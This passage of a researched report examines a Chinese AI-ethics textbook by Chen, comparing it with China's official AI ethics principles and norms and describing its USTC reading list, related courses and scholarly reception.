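China's official documents share much of Chen's vocabulary but very little of his economics. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* describes the governance principles of June 2019 as the most official statement of the country's approach to that date. The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, privacy, security and control, shared responsibility, open cooperation, and agile governance. They include positive aims, as Chen's mission does, but do not attribute AI's harms to the innovation system.

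The ethical norms of September 2021 are more detailed. Their six basic requirements are to promote human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, responsibility, and ethical literacy. The 2021 norms then divide eighteen specific requirements among four kinds of activity:

| Activity | Requirements | Examples of what people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 5 | Assess risks, use power properly, listen to those affected |
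| Research and development | 4 | Refuse unethical projects, improve data, avoid bias |
| Supply | 4 | Tell users about an AI's limits, plan for emergencies and compensation |
| Use | 5 | Learn what a product is suitable for, report faults, avoid misuse |

The norms place ultimate responsibility for machines on humans. People must also be able to refuse an AI service, leave it at any time and stop the system. Suppliers should offer vulnerable groups alternatives where necessary, which could matter to an old person who cannot operate a robot. The norms also require an understanding of what a product is suitable for. This resembles Chen's insistence on checking a setting before using AI in it, though the norms contain no test as definite as closedness.

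Chen wanted value-neutrality to be the basic ethical principle of scientific research, but the norms treat research as a regulated activity, and researchers are to build ethics into every stage. The norms also leave the profit motive in place. Companies must respect market rules and avoid monopolies, and officials should encourage the use of AI on practical social problems, but the norms do not propose replacing Schumpeterian innovation. They set no penalties, and they encourage ministries, companies and universities to write more specific rules.

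The 2026 pilot guideline from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments moves from principles to procedure. It sets out how to conduct and supervise ethics reviews of AI, according to Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026). Reviewers should consider six aspects, including well-being, fairness, controllability and privacy, and check matters such as whether the algorithm's design is reasonable. The guideline also supports standards, services, innovation, public education and training. Yao quotes an expert who wants companies and universities to develop technical tools such as explainable AI and deepfake detection. Chen called for practical rules like these in 2019, but by his later standard most of them address simple problems.

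No documentary evidence shows that Chen influenced any of these documents. His CAAI committee began work only three weeks before the 2019 principles came out, so it is unlikely to have shaped them much as a body. According to lecture slides hosted by TU Wien, a center led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to those principles. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022) attributes Chinese policy to a fairly stable group of officials, academics and companies, under government leadership. Chen could have contributed through such a group, but he may equally have got similar ideas from it.

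The official approach has reached Chen's own university, USTC. In April 2026 its Suzhou institute issued a charter for an ethics committee, citing the 2021 norms as part of its basis. Staff must apply for review before they begin research or teaching projects that raise questions of AI ethics. The committee resembles the separate ethics body that Chen proposed in 2019 and later stopped mentioning. Its power to review research fits poorly with his claim that research is usually value-neutral.

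## How has the book been taught and received?

The only documented use of the textbook is at USTC, its editor's university. The online training section of USTC's AI ethics website recommends the book and no other textbook. USTC gives no dates, lecturers, audience or syllabus for the training. The newest papers on the page are from 2021, so the page dates from that year or later.

No preface or publisher's description identifying the book's intended readers has turned up. The word 导引 in the title means an introduction or guide, and the opening pages apparently explain how neural networks work, which most computer science students would already know. This suggests that Chen also wanted readers from other departments. The evidence is not strong, because he also uses this explanation to argue for closedness, which would be new to computer scientists too.

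The training was more likely meant for graduate students, or teachers preparing their own courses, than for first-year students. USTC lists seven of the twelve recommended papers, and one of the three other books, under English titles. Two of the papers are specialist work on neural networks that few first-year students could follow.

### The reading list

Of the twelve papers, three are by Chen or are interviews with him. Xin Yao, the computer scientist who spoke at the same Hangzhou forum as Chen, co-wrote another three. USTC calls the page "expert recommendations", and lecturers often assign their own work, so Chen and Yao may have taught the training together, but nothing confirms this.

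Some of the other readings would give students reasons to disagree with Chen. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Hans Jonas argues that modern technology lets people harm future generations who cannot object, and that when so much is at stake, forecasts of bad outcomes should count for more than forecasts of good ones. Chen wanted evidence before taking forecasts of AI rule seriously, an approach that depends on the evidence arriving in time. A well-known weakness of Jonas's principle is that someone can imagine a disaster for almost any technology, and giving up a technology also does harm, for example to old people who go without care.

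Peter-Paul Verbeek's book is easier to reconcile with Chen's views. One of his main examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which shows the fetus as a separate patient and, by revealing possible defects, makes the parents responsible for a decision they would not otherwise have faced. Verbeek wants designers to anticipate such effects. Chen similarly complains that engineers leave ethical consequences out of their designs. Verbeek's example extends this complaint, because the scan changes what people think they ought to do, as well as helping or harming them.

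*The Great Demographic Reversal*, by the economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan, supports Chen on employment. They expect aging populations, above all China's, to make workers scarce and push up wages, while dementia requires more and more carers. If they are right, many machines will do work that no person is available to do. This argument is better than the one Chen gave in 2019 because it concerns the whole economy, not only dull jobs.

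Four of the twelve papers, the largest group, deal with value-sensitive design. A 2006 chapter by Batya Friedman, Peter Kahn and Alan Borning is a standard introduction to it. One of their cases is a large screen that gives people in a windowless office a live view of the plaza outside. The office workers benefit, but the passers-by did not choose to be on camera, so the researchers studied the passers-by's opinions too. The list also includes a 2009 chapter by Noëmi Manders-Huits and Jeroen van den Hoven, but not Manders-Huits's later criticism of the method, though Chen cites it.

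In one of the four, Zhang Haopeng and Xia Baohua use value-sensitive design to examine how artificial moral agents, systems meant to make moral judgments themselves, could be possible. Gu and Li survey ways to design such systems. Students would therefore encounter a question on which Chen has no known position.

Yao's papers are the most technical. The method they share keeps a population of models, makes altered copies of them, and scores every model on several objectives at once. It discards a model only if another one *dominates* it. For objectives f₁ to fₖ, where lower is better, model A dominates model B if

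fᵢ(A) ≤ fᵢ(B) for every i, and fⱼ(A) < fⱼ(B) for at least one j

Suppose one hiring model makes errors in 10% of cases, with an 8-point gap between its error rates for men and women, and another makes errors in 13% of cases, with a 3-point gap. We keep both because neither dominates the other. We discard a third model with 14% errors and a 5-point gap because the second model is better on both measures.

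The 2006 and 2010 papers use the method to build groups of neural networks that are accurate but make different mistakes, so that the mistakes partly cancel out. These papers have little to do with ethics, but the 2021 paper applies the same approach to fairness. Reading the papers in order might show a computer science student that some ethical problems can be put in familiar terms, although it could also give the impression that ethics is mostly a matter of adding another objective.

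*An Overview of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Yao later co-wrote, begins with four concerns: privacy leakage, discrimination, unemployment and security risks. The list of titles covers discrimination directly and unemployment indirectly, but no title mentions privacy or security. It also includes nothing on law or the Chinese debate over Confucian robots, and none of China's official documents, such as the national norms of September 2021. The textbook itself may fill some of these gaps.

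### Courses at USTC and elsewhere

USTC also offered an undergraduate course on the subject in autumn 2021, called "Artificial Intelligence and Technology Ethics". It was one of the university's core general-education courses, which are meant for students in different fields. Zhongguo Keda Bao (2021), the university's newspaper, reports on three online guest lectures that November, which covered several topics missing from the reading list.

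Liang Zheng, a professor of public management at Tsinghua University, argued that the risks of AI come from both the technology and the social conditions in which it is used. Liang proposed combining the ethical awareness of individual innovators with government regulation, industry self-regulation and public supervision. By Chen's later standard, most of these measures would solve only simple problems.

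The researcher Gu Xinyi came closer to Chen. Gu called companies the main actors in putting AI ethics into practice, and proposed mechanisms inside the firm to make economic and social benefit reinforce each other. Gong-Yi innovation has much the same aim. But Gu treated ethics as something firms now compete on, whereas Chen thinks commerce and ethics conflict at a deep level.

Hou Dongde of Southwest University of Political Science and Law gave the law lecture and argued that AI does not qualify as a legal person and that the law should treat it as an object. On this view, AI output lacks the originality that copyright requires, but it can be protected by neighboring rights, the kind that performers and record producers have. Hou acknowledged that legal scholars disagree about this. The lecture also covered civil, criminal and administrative liability for harm, which would have given students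 more detail on responsibility than Chen's known statements do.

Zhongguo Keda Bao mentions neither Chen nor the textbook. The book would have suited the course because it came from the same university at about the same time, and the schools of computer science and humanities jointly signed the newspaper's report. Whether students used the book is unknown.

Searches also found no syllabus, library course list or teaching award from another university that names the book. Chinese universities keep many course documents on internal networks, so this absence is weak evidence of how widely teachers used it.

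There was some demand for such a book. At SUSTech, Yao's university in Shenzhen, the computer science department teaches *Computational Ethics*, a three-credit elective, in Chinese and English. In *Computer Ethics*, Li Chao (2022), a computer architecture specialist at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes coming to teach the subject. Li began developing a general course on ethical problems in computer science in 2016, took ethics training from the university's teaching center, and in 2020 read more than ten books on ethics and the philosophy of technology to revise the material. A textbook by another engineer could have saved Li some of that work, but there is no sign that either course adopted Chen's.

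### Reviews and citations

No review of the book has turned up in any language. The only public judgment of it is the recommendation by USTC, which employs the editor and owns the press. The recommendation shows that the university considered the book suitable for its own training, but it is not an independent assessment.

Chen's articles have had more visible influence than the textbook, though partly among colleagues. In *Development Trends of Ethical Research on Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Wang, Sun and Xu (2023) analyzed 638 English-language papers on the ethics of medical AI. All three work at USTC, and Xu Fei appears to have co-written the paper on AI's "value non-neutrality" on the university's reading list. They cite Chen's 2021 article, not the textbook, for a short history of AI ethics in which people first agreed that the field was necessary, then guidelines converged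 on broadly the same content, and now researchers study whole systems of ethics.

Wang and colleagues find a similar shift in medicine, from principles toward systems of governance. Their keyword counts support this only weakly. Between 2017 and 2021, "regulation" appeared 11 times and "health policy" 3 times, compared with 92 times for "ethics". The number of papers was also rising fast, so new keywords would have appeared whether or not the field was changing direction.

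They also recommend "closed" social experiments, which would test ethical rules for medical AI in a limited setting and adjust them based on how patients and other users respond. Chen uses the same Chinese word, closedness (封闭性), for the conditions under which a machine is reliable, while they use it for the trial of a rule. They do not credit the idea to Chen, but such trials would be a sensible addition to his account, because a rule that works in one hospital may fail in another for reasons its authors did not consider.

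The fullest discussion of Chen abroad is Hou Naizhen's Japanese survey, which does not mention the textbook. The survey appeared in June 2022 but covers work only up to January 2021, so it would not include a book published later that year.

Hou's survey presents Chen mainly as a representative of the CAAI committee, which Hou expects to become an important center for AI ethics in China. Most of its account of Chen's ideas comes from a single article in *金融电子化*, a trade magazine on financial technology, and Hou cites only two pages of Chen's longer paper in *Philosophical Research*. Japanese readers would have learned much about Chen's three worries and his plan for research bodies, but only a sentence or so about Gong-Yi innovation and nothing about closedness.

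Hou also reports no criticism of Chen, whereas JeeLoo Liu's proposal for Confucian robots drew two detailed replies from Chinese scholars. Wu Tongli objected that Liu had turned virtues that depend on context into fixed rules. Fang Xudong argued that a robot that put loyalty to its role first could be indifferent to morality, contrary to the Confucian text *Mencius*, in which anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels moved to help. Hou did not aim to cover every paper, so replies to Chen may exist elsewhere.
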